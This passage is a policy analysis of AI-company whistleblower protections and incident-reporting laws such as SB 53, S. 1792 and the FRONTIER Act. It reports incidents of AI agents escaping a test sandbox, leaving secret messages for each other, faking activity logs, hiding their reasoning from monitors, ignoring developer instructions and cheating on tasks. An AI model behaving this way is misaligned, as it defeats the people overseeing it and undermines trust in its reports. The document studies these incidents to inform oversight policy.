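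Published reports are also selective in what they include. In Manifold's collection, companies fully explained the root cause in only 24 per cent of incidents and identified the exact model and version in 12 per cent. Without those facts, an outsider cannot tell whether two accidents had the same cause or whether a model still in use was involved.

Companies also have a commercial reason to disclose less than their rivals. If one developer publishes every case of deception in training and another publishes none, the first will look more dangerous even if its models are safer. OpenAI says it wants to work out more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, which could reduce this problem if the others joined in.

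The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products, including by concealing known weaknesses. But it must first learn of the weakness, and when a model misbehaves during training, the company's own staff may be the only people who know.

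## Leaks and whistleblowing by AI company staff

Employees of an AI company can tell outsiders about dangers the company has kept to itself. They are whistleblowers if they report wrongdoing or danger through a legally protected route. Going to the press or another outsider without permission is leaking, and the law usually doesn't protect it.

Many of today's AI models write out their reasoning in text, which helps staff check what a model is trying to do. Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer in California learns that her company plans to train a more capable model whose reasoning nobody will be able to read, and she thinks people could lose control of it. She can take her concern to the company, a regulator, Congress, an outside researcher or a reporter.

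### When the danger is legal

Most whistleblower laws protect only people who report lawbreaking. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, forbids employers to punish employees who tell a government agency or a superior about something they reasonably believe violates a law or regulation. It would protect an engineer who reported tax fraud, but not one who reported a legal plan for a new AI model that worried her.

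In 2024, departing OpenAI employees had to promise in writing never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake, and that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

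Lawmakers have since tried to protect some reports of danger even when no law has been broken. The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), has not passed.

| Whom the employee tells | SB 53 | S. 1792, if it passed |
|---|---|---|
| A manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Protected | Protected |
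| A regulator | Protected for the state Attorney General or a federal authority | Protected, but the bill does not mention state officials |
| Congress | Unclear | Protected |
| An outside researcher | Not protected | Not protected |
| The press or the public | Not protected | Not protected |

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety team member plainly qualifies, but an engineer who builds models and has no safety duties may not. The definition does not mention contractors or former staff.

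The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53's rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be one of the kinds the law lists, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

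The engineer's worry falls into one of the listed categories, but she would have to explain how it could lead to harm on that scale. So would anyone who wanted to report a break-in like the one at the Australian Medicare portal, which itself did little damage.

The narrow definition of a covered employee matters less when the company has broken the law, because section 1102.5 protects any employee who tells the government about a violation of a state statute. An engineer with no safety duties would therefore be protected if she reported that her employer had hidden a critical safety incident from the state, but not if she reported a dangerous training run that was legal.

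### Telling the company

A covered employee can report a problem to a manager, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct it. SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The company must give the person who used the channel monthly updates on the investigation, and must show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It may not use a contract to prevent a protected disclosure, so an agreement like OpenAI's of 2024 could not stop a covered employee from making one.

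If the company punishes her anyway, she can sue. She must show that her report was a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A court can order the company to stop punishing her and to pay her legal fees.

These rules protect the employee's job but do not make the company act on her warning. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. Someone who read only the company's own publications would not have learned of those warnings.

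It is also hard to tell why an employee lost her job. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure had nothing to do with those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, argue that almost no one could prove the firing was retaliation. The timing alone does not prove it. SB 53 would probably not have helped her, because harm to children from a consumer product falls well outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

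### Telling a regulator

Apart from SB 53, an employee who goes to the authorities has to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that supports AI staff who speak out, describe several of them:

- Federal criminal law punishes retaliation against someone who gives a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence, with up to ten years in prison.
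- The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud.
- A law on federal contractors protects their employees when they report certain kinds of wrongdoing.

The criminal law would not help the engineer, because she has no offence to report. Sarbanes-Oxley would help only if her employer had misled its shareholders, for example about the safety of its models. The act has become more relevant to AI because Anthropic's shares were trading publicly by November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too...*. The Securities and Exchange Commission may also pay people who report securities fraud.

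The contractor law looks more promising, because it covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" as well as lawbreaking. Several frontier developers have federal contracts, but a company would probably argue that the danger must be connected to the contract, so the law may not protect an engineer who reports a danger from a commercial model.

A report to a regulator may lead to an investigation, but the public learns very little from it. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's Public Records Act. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish an anonymised, combined summary of them each year, so a journalist may learn that employees made reports but not what happened or where.

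### Telling Congress

SB 53 protects disclosures to "a federal authority" but doesn't specify whether that includes a senator's office. S. 1792 would protect disclosures to any member or committee of Congress.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a security lapse that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. They could also report a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that they would have to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. The engineer would be much better protected than under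 SB 53, because her job would not have to include safety duties and she would not have to forecast 50 casualties.

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Labor Department had not decided within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. She would generally have six years from the retaliation to sue. If she won, she would get her job back with her seniority intact, double back pay with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and her employer could not force her into arbitration first.

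That last provision is aimed at agreements like OpenAI's. The bill's lead sponsor is Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican. His office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements deter AI staff from going to the federal government, including Congress.

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but find several gaps in it. They think the words "failure to appropriately respond" would give employers a ready defence, because a company could point to almost any response, however cosmetic, and the employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. Letting a company fix a problem before its staff report it externally has some merit, but the bill already protects people who raise problems internally. The wording would put the burden of proof on the whistleblower, who has less access to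 the facts than the company.

They also note that the bill covers violations of federal law but not of state AI laws, though states have legislated on AI faster than Congress. The bill might not protect a researcher who told a federal agency that her employer was breaking SB 53, unless the violation also involved a substantial danger. The bill also doesn't mention equity, which can be a large part of a senior employee's pay, or visas, which many foreign employees would lose along with their jobs.

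Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, and 22 groups later wrote to the committee's chairman in support. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

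Other AI bills were stuck too. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and that Senator John Kennedy, who was pushing his own, thought passing one "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and probably also in the weeks after them. A bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

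The next Congress may be more useful to an employee with something to disclose. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) tracks lawmakers' promises to investigate AI companies. A committee can subpoena an employee, and a confidentiality agreement does not excuse a witness from testifying, but the committee has to know whom to call.

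### Talking to an outside researcher

AI companies sometimes work with independent safety researchers, who understand the technical problems better than most regulators. Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 protects an employee who confides in these researchers. The risk became obvious on 1 October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, describes a leak at OpenAI and the company's response. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the story "confused". Within weeks the company began investigating the leak.

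Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected the leak had come through Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with him to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings that began at the same time.

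OpenAI says it did not fire them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, and that its investigation found they had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information". It says Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason it fired them.

The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and that OpenAI never told them in writing what they had supposedly mishandled. All three had been pressing for more cooperation between companies on safety. Balesni wanted companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss his proposal, and that he then showed Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Korbak also had an official reason to talk to Greenblatt, because OpenAI had assigned him to work with METR, an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging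 Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's e-mail. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake, and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

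*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch and two colleagues, 2026) points out that the firings came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord committing companies to work with independent auditors. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, thinks the differing reasons look like pretexts. Koch and Wiblin both write as advocates for AI staff who speak out, but they are right that OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled.

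However, a company that has just seen a report about its secret model designs has good reason to look for the source, and it is fair to ask about disappearing messages. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Whatever their purpose, they erased evidence that might have cleared the researchers or confirmed the company's suspicions.

If the three sued under SB 53, their talks with Greenblatt would not count as protected disclosures. They would have to show that what they said inside the company met the law's standard for danger and contributed to their firing. OpenAI would respond with its findings about sensitive information, and a court could then examine the evidence.

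Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is hardly a neutral witness, but this fear is plausible and could also weaken the work of evaluators whom companies let inside. He wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors.

Outside evaluators also lack protection. A researcher at an evaluation group may see that a developer has published only its better test results. On a plain reading, S. 1792 would not protect her if she reported the developer, because she works for the group. Gitau and colleagues warn that such narrow definitions have caused harm before. According to two senators who wrote the Sarbanes-Oxley protections, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under that law, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary of the listed company. Congress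 later extended the law to subsidiaries.

### Talking to the press

An employee who gives a reporter confidential information about a danger that breaks no law has almost no protection in the United States. Federal labour law protects many employees who talk to the press about their own working conditions, but that protection generally does not extend to concerns about public safety. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting employees who go public if internal or official reporting has failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious. The European Union's whistleblower directive has a similar rule for breaches of the EU laws it covers.

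Some employees speak under their own names and give up their jobs. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 and, in a post on X, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The post spread widely, and within days the heads of both companies were calling for a slower pace of development. Coxon mainly gave his judgement of where the industry was heading, and a journalist could not have used the post to reconstruct any particular accident.

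Others stay in their jobs and talk anonymously. On 24 November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about the companies' unreleased models. According to IBTimes UK's summary, sources described tests in which some models concealed how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Sources also said the models had been difficult, and at times impossible, to control. One researcher predicted that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully".

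Some sources thought the companies could solve the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Business Today's *Stop training new models* adds that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for a recent model to strengthen security.

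Two dozen sources at two companies are much harder to dismiss than one, and the companies' quoted replies did not deny the central claim. But readers cannot tell how many of the sources saw the tests themselves rather than hearing about them from colleagues. The summaries also do not identify the test in which control failed, its date or the model version, which an outsider would need to investigate further. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded that the public deserved to hear from the employees directly. If Congress had passed S. 1792, the employees could have gone to him with legal protection.

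A leaked document is easier to check than an unnamed person's account. Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Among other things, the draft would have barred states from requiring AI companies to report incidents. Overriding state laws with a federal one in this way is called preemption. After the draft leaked, critics could examine its exact wording, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the preemption provisions. The leak may have come from someone outside the company, since Anthropic had shown the draft to others.

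### Arguments against wider protection

The most common objection to wider protection for whistleblowers is that it would expose trade secrets. Rivals and foreign governments would like to know how the best models work, and a disgruntled employee could present a leak as a safety warning. Companies are cautious even with the outside evaluators they let in. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, but it tells its employees not to share model architectures with them because the risk of such details leaking is high.

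This is a good argument against protecting every disclosure to the press, but a much weaker one against protecting confidential reports to officials. Since 2016, federal law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That law doesn't protect the engineer either, because the danger in her case is lawful. Congress could extend the protection to reports of serious danger without letting secrets reach competitors.

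Leaks raise the same security concern as publishing accident files. But staff are also the most likely to notice that a company guards its models badly, and S. 1792 lists such lapses among the things they could report.

Employees can also be wrong. An engineer may see one alarming test and not know that another team has already dealt with it. Whistleblower laws generally accept this risk by requiring only a reasonable belief. They stop the employer from punishing the employee, but they do not oblige anyone to believe her. A mistaken report to a regulator wastes some officials' time, whereas a mistaken public warning can frighten people and damage a company before anyone has checked it. This difference is a reason to protect confidential reports generously, but public ones only when the other routes have failed or the danger cannot wait. Companies would still complain that the employee decides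 when a route has failed, but she would risk a court later disagreeing with her.

### Insiders in place of records requests

An insider can describe what nobody wrote down. The researchers say OpenAI gave them no written explanation, so the public knows about the meetings where it fired them only from people who attended.

An employee of a private company can still talk to outsiders, who don't have to know what to ask for. The Sunshine Project found the infections at Texas A&M by working through a list of laboratories, but an insider can bring the news to a journalist who had no reason to suspect anything.

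But the insider chooses what to disclose. When Texas A&M handed over its e-mails, the group could read what officials had written to one another without expecting anyone else to see it. A source usually passes on material that supports her own view, and even an honest one may have seen only her team's part of the problem. A reporter can ask for dates, documents and the names of other people who were present, then check these against what the company has published.

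Insiders also can't be relied on to report accidents. Nobody at Texas A&M told the CDC about the Brucella infection until outsiders asked, although several people there knew. If everyone who knows about an accident thinks it was minor or fears losing their job, nobody leaks it, and outsiders can't distinguish that silence from a good safety record. Employees with savings and other job offers are likely to be the most able to speak, while an employee whose visa depends on the company may know just as much and have far more to lose.

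No court can enforce a journalist's request to an insider. A source can stop replying, and the company can deny the story without producing any records.

A tip is often most useful as the start of a records request. If an employee tells a journalist which federal agency her company told about an accident, and when, the journalist knows which agency's records to request and for which week.

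## Requiring companies to report incidents to government

Lawmakers can get accident records into government files by requiring companies to report their accidents. Biology laboratories that hold select agents have had to report accidents for years, and frontier AI developers have had to since January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect. A laboratory must report a pathogen's release even if nobody falls ill, while a developer that loses control of a model usually has to tell California only if people die or get hurt or the damage is enormous.

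### The select agent rule

A laboratory that discovers the theft, loss or release of a select agent must tell the CDC or the Department of Agriculture immediately, by telephone, fax or e-mail, and send a completed form within seven calendar days. If an agent is missing, the first notice must name it, estimate how much is gone and when it disappeared, and identify the building and room. It must also list the law enforcement agencies the laboratory has told or plans to tell, according to the rule as reprinted on the website CustomsMobile.

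The Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 3* page defines a "release" as an exposure at work or an escape beyond the containment area's primary barriers, such as a safety cabinet. Nobody has to become ill for an incident to count, so Texas A&M's excuse that it had to report only confirmed illnesses would fail under this wording.

Private laboratories have the same duty as public ones, so a biotech firm that holds Brucella must report an exposure just as a state university must. APHIS and CDC, the two agencies that run the programme, say in their guidance on the form that the duty also covers clinical and diagnostic laboratories that find a select agent in a specimen. A hospital that never meant to hold one may therefore have to report.

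A laboratory that fails to report risks a fine and an order to stop its select agent work, as happened to Texas A&M. Because the agencies are not allowed to release the notifications, the public sees only the programme's annual reports. These give national totals of thefts, losses and releases without naming laboratories, so an outsider can't tell from them whether a particular laboratory had an accident.

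### The AI rules

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". The three laws define the term identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents".

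| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select agent rule | Theft, loss or release, including exposure at work | Immediately, then a form within 7 days | CDC or Department of Agriculture | $500,000 per violation for an institution | National totals |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or for 24-hour reports the police or another suitable authority | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Yearly anonymised summary |
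| RAISE Act | Same definition as SB 53 | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yearly report by that office |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights rules, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Little, since officials must protect confidential information |

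The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes the vague European deadline specific. Companies that signed the code, including OpenAI, have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It is unclear how far the European duty covers accidents like the Hugging Face attack, because one of the models involved was unreleased and the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market.

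SB 53's duty to report applies to every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its fines apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, so a smaller developer could fail to report an incident without risking a fine under the act. The maximum fine is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Texas A&M, a public university, paid the same amount in 2008.

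The 15 days start when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident". A company could argue that it discovers one only when its lawyers conclude that the event meets the definition, much as a listed company's deadline under the SEC's rule starts when it decides that an incident is material.

The report can be very short. It must give the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event was associated with the company's internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report when it learns more, but doesn't have to. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would have wanted to know about the Hugging Face attack, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency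 Services no express power to demand such answers.

### What happens to a report in California

Developers send their reports through a confidential channel on the website of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Members of the public can report incidents too, so Hugging Face could have filed a report about the attack on its own systems. But the office is only required to review reports from developers.

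The reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act. California's constitution requires legislators to justify any new limit on access to official documents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) justifies this one on the grounds that publishing the reports could endanger people or interfere with the response to an incident.

That is a good reason to keep a report secret while a company is still fixing a flaw, but a weak one years after the fix, and the exemption has no end date. The exemption also covers the entire report. By contrast, the Texas Attorney General made Texas A&M release general descriptions of its laboratories, even though state law protected the exact location of dangerous agents.

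SB 53 provides an annual summary instead of public access to incident reports. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the Legislature and the Governor anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California's calendar of official reports lists one summary a year, under *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

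The first summary may contain almost nothing. At a hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said no frontier company's models had met the law's thresholds when it passed, according to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. If the total is zero, readers won't be able to tell whether the developers had no serious accidents, had accidents that fell outside the definition, or failed to report.

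A requester still has a few options. The exemption covers incident reports, so the office's own e-mails about whether an event met the definition are worth requesting, although other exemptions may apply. The office may send reports to the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies and the federal government. A copy that reaches a federal agency is an agency record, and California's exemption doesn't bind that agency. The agency would probably claim Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information. A victim that filed its own report can still publish it.

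### The Hugging Face attack under SB 53

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four ways, and the Hugging Face attack clearly fails three of them.

| Type of incident | Did the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this results in death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, because the harm fell far short of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
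| A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt, although the models had escaped OpenAI's control |
| A model deceives its developer to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth type has three conditions, one of which is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Mission Local, the independent report METR and Redwood Research published in late August found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. The faked logs are hard to explain except as an attempt to mislead their readers.

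The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena point out that this excludes only tests designed to provoke deception, while OpenAI's test measured how well its models could exploit software flaws. The wording of the law supports them, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

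Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet, because the attack injured nobody, did limited financial damage and fell far short of the mass casualties the law is meant to address. However, the condition concerns risk, not damage. The law's list of catastrophic events includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and the agents did both. The law does not specify what the increase should be measured against or how large it must be.

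California officials decided that the attack did not qualify. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that it "did not meet the threshold". He said this 16 days before the independent report came out, so he may not have known about the faked logs.

Based on the facts public in July, OpenAI probably did not have to report the attack. By the end of August the case that it had to was much stronger, although the last condition still left room for dispute. If the duty applied, the deadline would have been 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents. Rob Bonta, the state's Attorney General, has announced an investigation into the attack.

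Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't tell whether an event shows deception or increased risk until someone has investigated it, and the purpose of a report is to start that investigation.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an obvious interest in being right. But OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, publicly asked California to toughen SB 53 a month after the attack, Fortune (2026) reported.

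Officials may have learned about the attack from OpenAI without a law requiring the company to report it. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities. A requester can use FOIA to ask for any messages the company sent to a federal agency.

### Harm or near misses

Limiting reports to serious harm keeps their number manageable. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Models also often misbehave in tests. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If developers had to report every attempt, a small state office would soon stop reading the reports.

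But a reporting duty adds most when it covers near misses, since officials would mostly learn about mass casualties from the news anyway. Arnold and Llerena would make companies report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety measures. They also want an agency to have the power to refine the list, since companies could argue at length about what counts as unexpected.

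The select agent rule suggests a simpler test. Laboratory staff must report a release if the pathogen got past a barrier or exposed a worker. They don't first have to judge how dangerous it was. An AI rule could likewise require a report whenever a model leaves its test environment without permission or breaks into another organisation's computers. Companies can usually tell from logs whether that happened, without deciding what the model was trying to do. Such a rule would have covered the Hugging Face attack, the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed and the intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal.

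It would not cover deception that stays inside the company's own systems. The Astra model that wrote itself instructions to ignore the developer's messages crossed no such barrier. Lawmakers who wanted reports of such cases would need to add a second trigger.

### How soon, to whom and under whose name

Fast reports matter most when someone can still act on them. A worker exposed to Brucella may need antibiotics, and if an AI agent steals a company's passwords, the company needs to change them. But a developer knows little in the first few days, and the engineers who would write the report are often the people trying to stop the damage.

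Laboratories give a short notice first and file the form later, and Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar split for AI when a full report would get in the way of the response. A quick notice seems feasible, since OpenAI published a first statement one day after tracing the Hugging Face attack and a full account five weeks later. A deadline would have made more difference in the Medicare case. OpenAI had logged that intrusion by 12 August, so a 15-day limit would have expired by 27 August, two weeks before the company e-mailed Services Australia.

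Neither SB 53 nor the reporting section of the main federal bill would have required that e-mail, because both require reports to officials, not victims. KQED contrasts this with California's data-breach law, which makes hacked companies disclose that they lost people's data. Requiring companies to tell victims would take them little effort. It would also help the public, because a victim may be a government body covered by a records law, as in Australia, or may choose to publish what it knows, as Hugging Face did.

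A state agency can start receiving incident reports without waiting for Congress, but Arnold and Llerena argue that reports are of little use to an agency with limited authority. They expect the federal government to lead on threats to national security. However, centralising reports in Washington can make it harder for outsiders to see them. When Protect Democracy asked four federal bodies for records about AI companies, the bodies found 30 records and released none.

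Lawmakers must also decide whether to publish companies' names. With names, a journalist can compare developers, look for repeated accidents and ask each company what it changed. But names can also make a company that searches hard for problems look more dangerous than one that doesn't. For this reason, Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. However, so few companies train frontier models that a reader who follows the news could often guess which one an anonymous report described.

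### Whether confidentiality brings more reports

Supporters of confidentiality argue that companies will report more, and more candidly, if they know that rivals, plaintiffs and journalists won't read their reports. Lawyers who expect a report to be published will cut it down to the legal minimum. A public report that describes a security flaw could also help attackers.

The Texas A&M case does not fit this argument well. The university had to report incidents to the CDC, and the CDC could not publish what it received, so the university had little reason to fear publicity from a report. It still did not report until an outsider asked for its records.

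Texas A&M kept silent, but other laboratories did report exposures to the CDC, and some might not have done so if the reports had been public. Still, a regulator that relies on confidential reports also needs a way to find the accidents that nobody reports. At Texas A&M that was a state records law, which let outsiders read the university's e-mails. If a private AI company fails to report, the regulator has to hope that an employee, a victim or an inspector finds out.

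A law could also keep technical details confidential but require the regulator to publish the company's name, the date and the type of incident, either at once or after the company has fixed the flaw. Most of the candid material would stay protected, and a victim or employee who knew of an accident could check whether the company had reported it.

### The federal bills

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the same day.

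The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses SB 53's four types of incident, but it would make two of them, unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, reportable even if they caused no death or injury. The developer would have to report within 72 hours of learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred, so it could not wait for a final legal opinion. It would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could require more detail than California does.

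Under this bill, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face attack. It might have had to report as early as late May, about six weeks before the attack, when its staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. That depends on whether this access counted as "loss of control", which the bill does not define.

A frontier developer of any size could be fined up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. At the maximum rate, a developer that went 14 months without reporting an incident, as Texas A&M did, could be fined more than $400 million. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. California's emergency office has no such power under SB 53.

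The public would learn little more than it does under SB 53. Companies would submit reports confidentially, and officials would have to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The Under Secretary would give Congress and the President a yearly anonymised summary starting in 2028, a year after California's first summary is due.

State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and could sue companies that broke the rules. Since state officials would then hold copies, a requester might try a state public-records law, as the Sunshine Project did in Texas. The result would depend on each state's exemptions and on the conditions that federal regulations attached to the copies.

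In return, Section 9 would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in the same areas: incident reporting, transparency about catastrophic risk, and outside audits. The summary from Trahan's office says the clause targets closely related state laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The clause would not affect general laws, rules for people who use AI, laws protecting children, or states' rules on their own purchases. It doesn't mention whistleblower protections, so it is uncertain whether SB 53's would survive.

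In June Obernolte and Trahan released an earlier, broader version, a 269-page draft that would have blocked state laws on how companies build AI models, but only for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The sponsors later split it into 11 bills. The Trump administration had already tried to discourage state AI laws without Congress, through a December 2025 executive order that directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous.

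Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed a separate AI Incident Reporting Act. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* explains that the Commerce Department would decide which models were powerful enough to cover. Their developers would have seven days to report incidents such as a model's attempt to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, the theft of its weights, or evidence that it could, on its own, speed up the development of more powerful AI. They could file a first report quickly and add to it later. For the most serious incidents, the department would have to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs within 48 hours.

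Moran's bill covers near misses more fully than SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, since an attempt to evade oversight would count even if it failed and hurt nobody. It would also send reports of the worst cases directly to Congress, which can hold hearings and publish what it learns.

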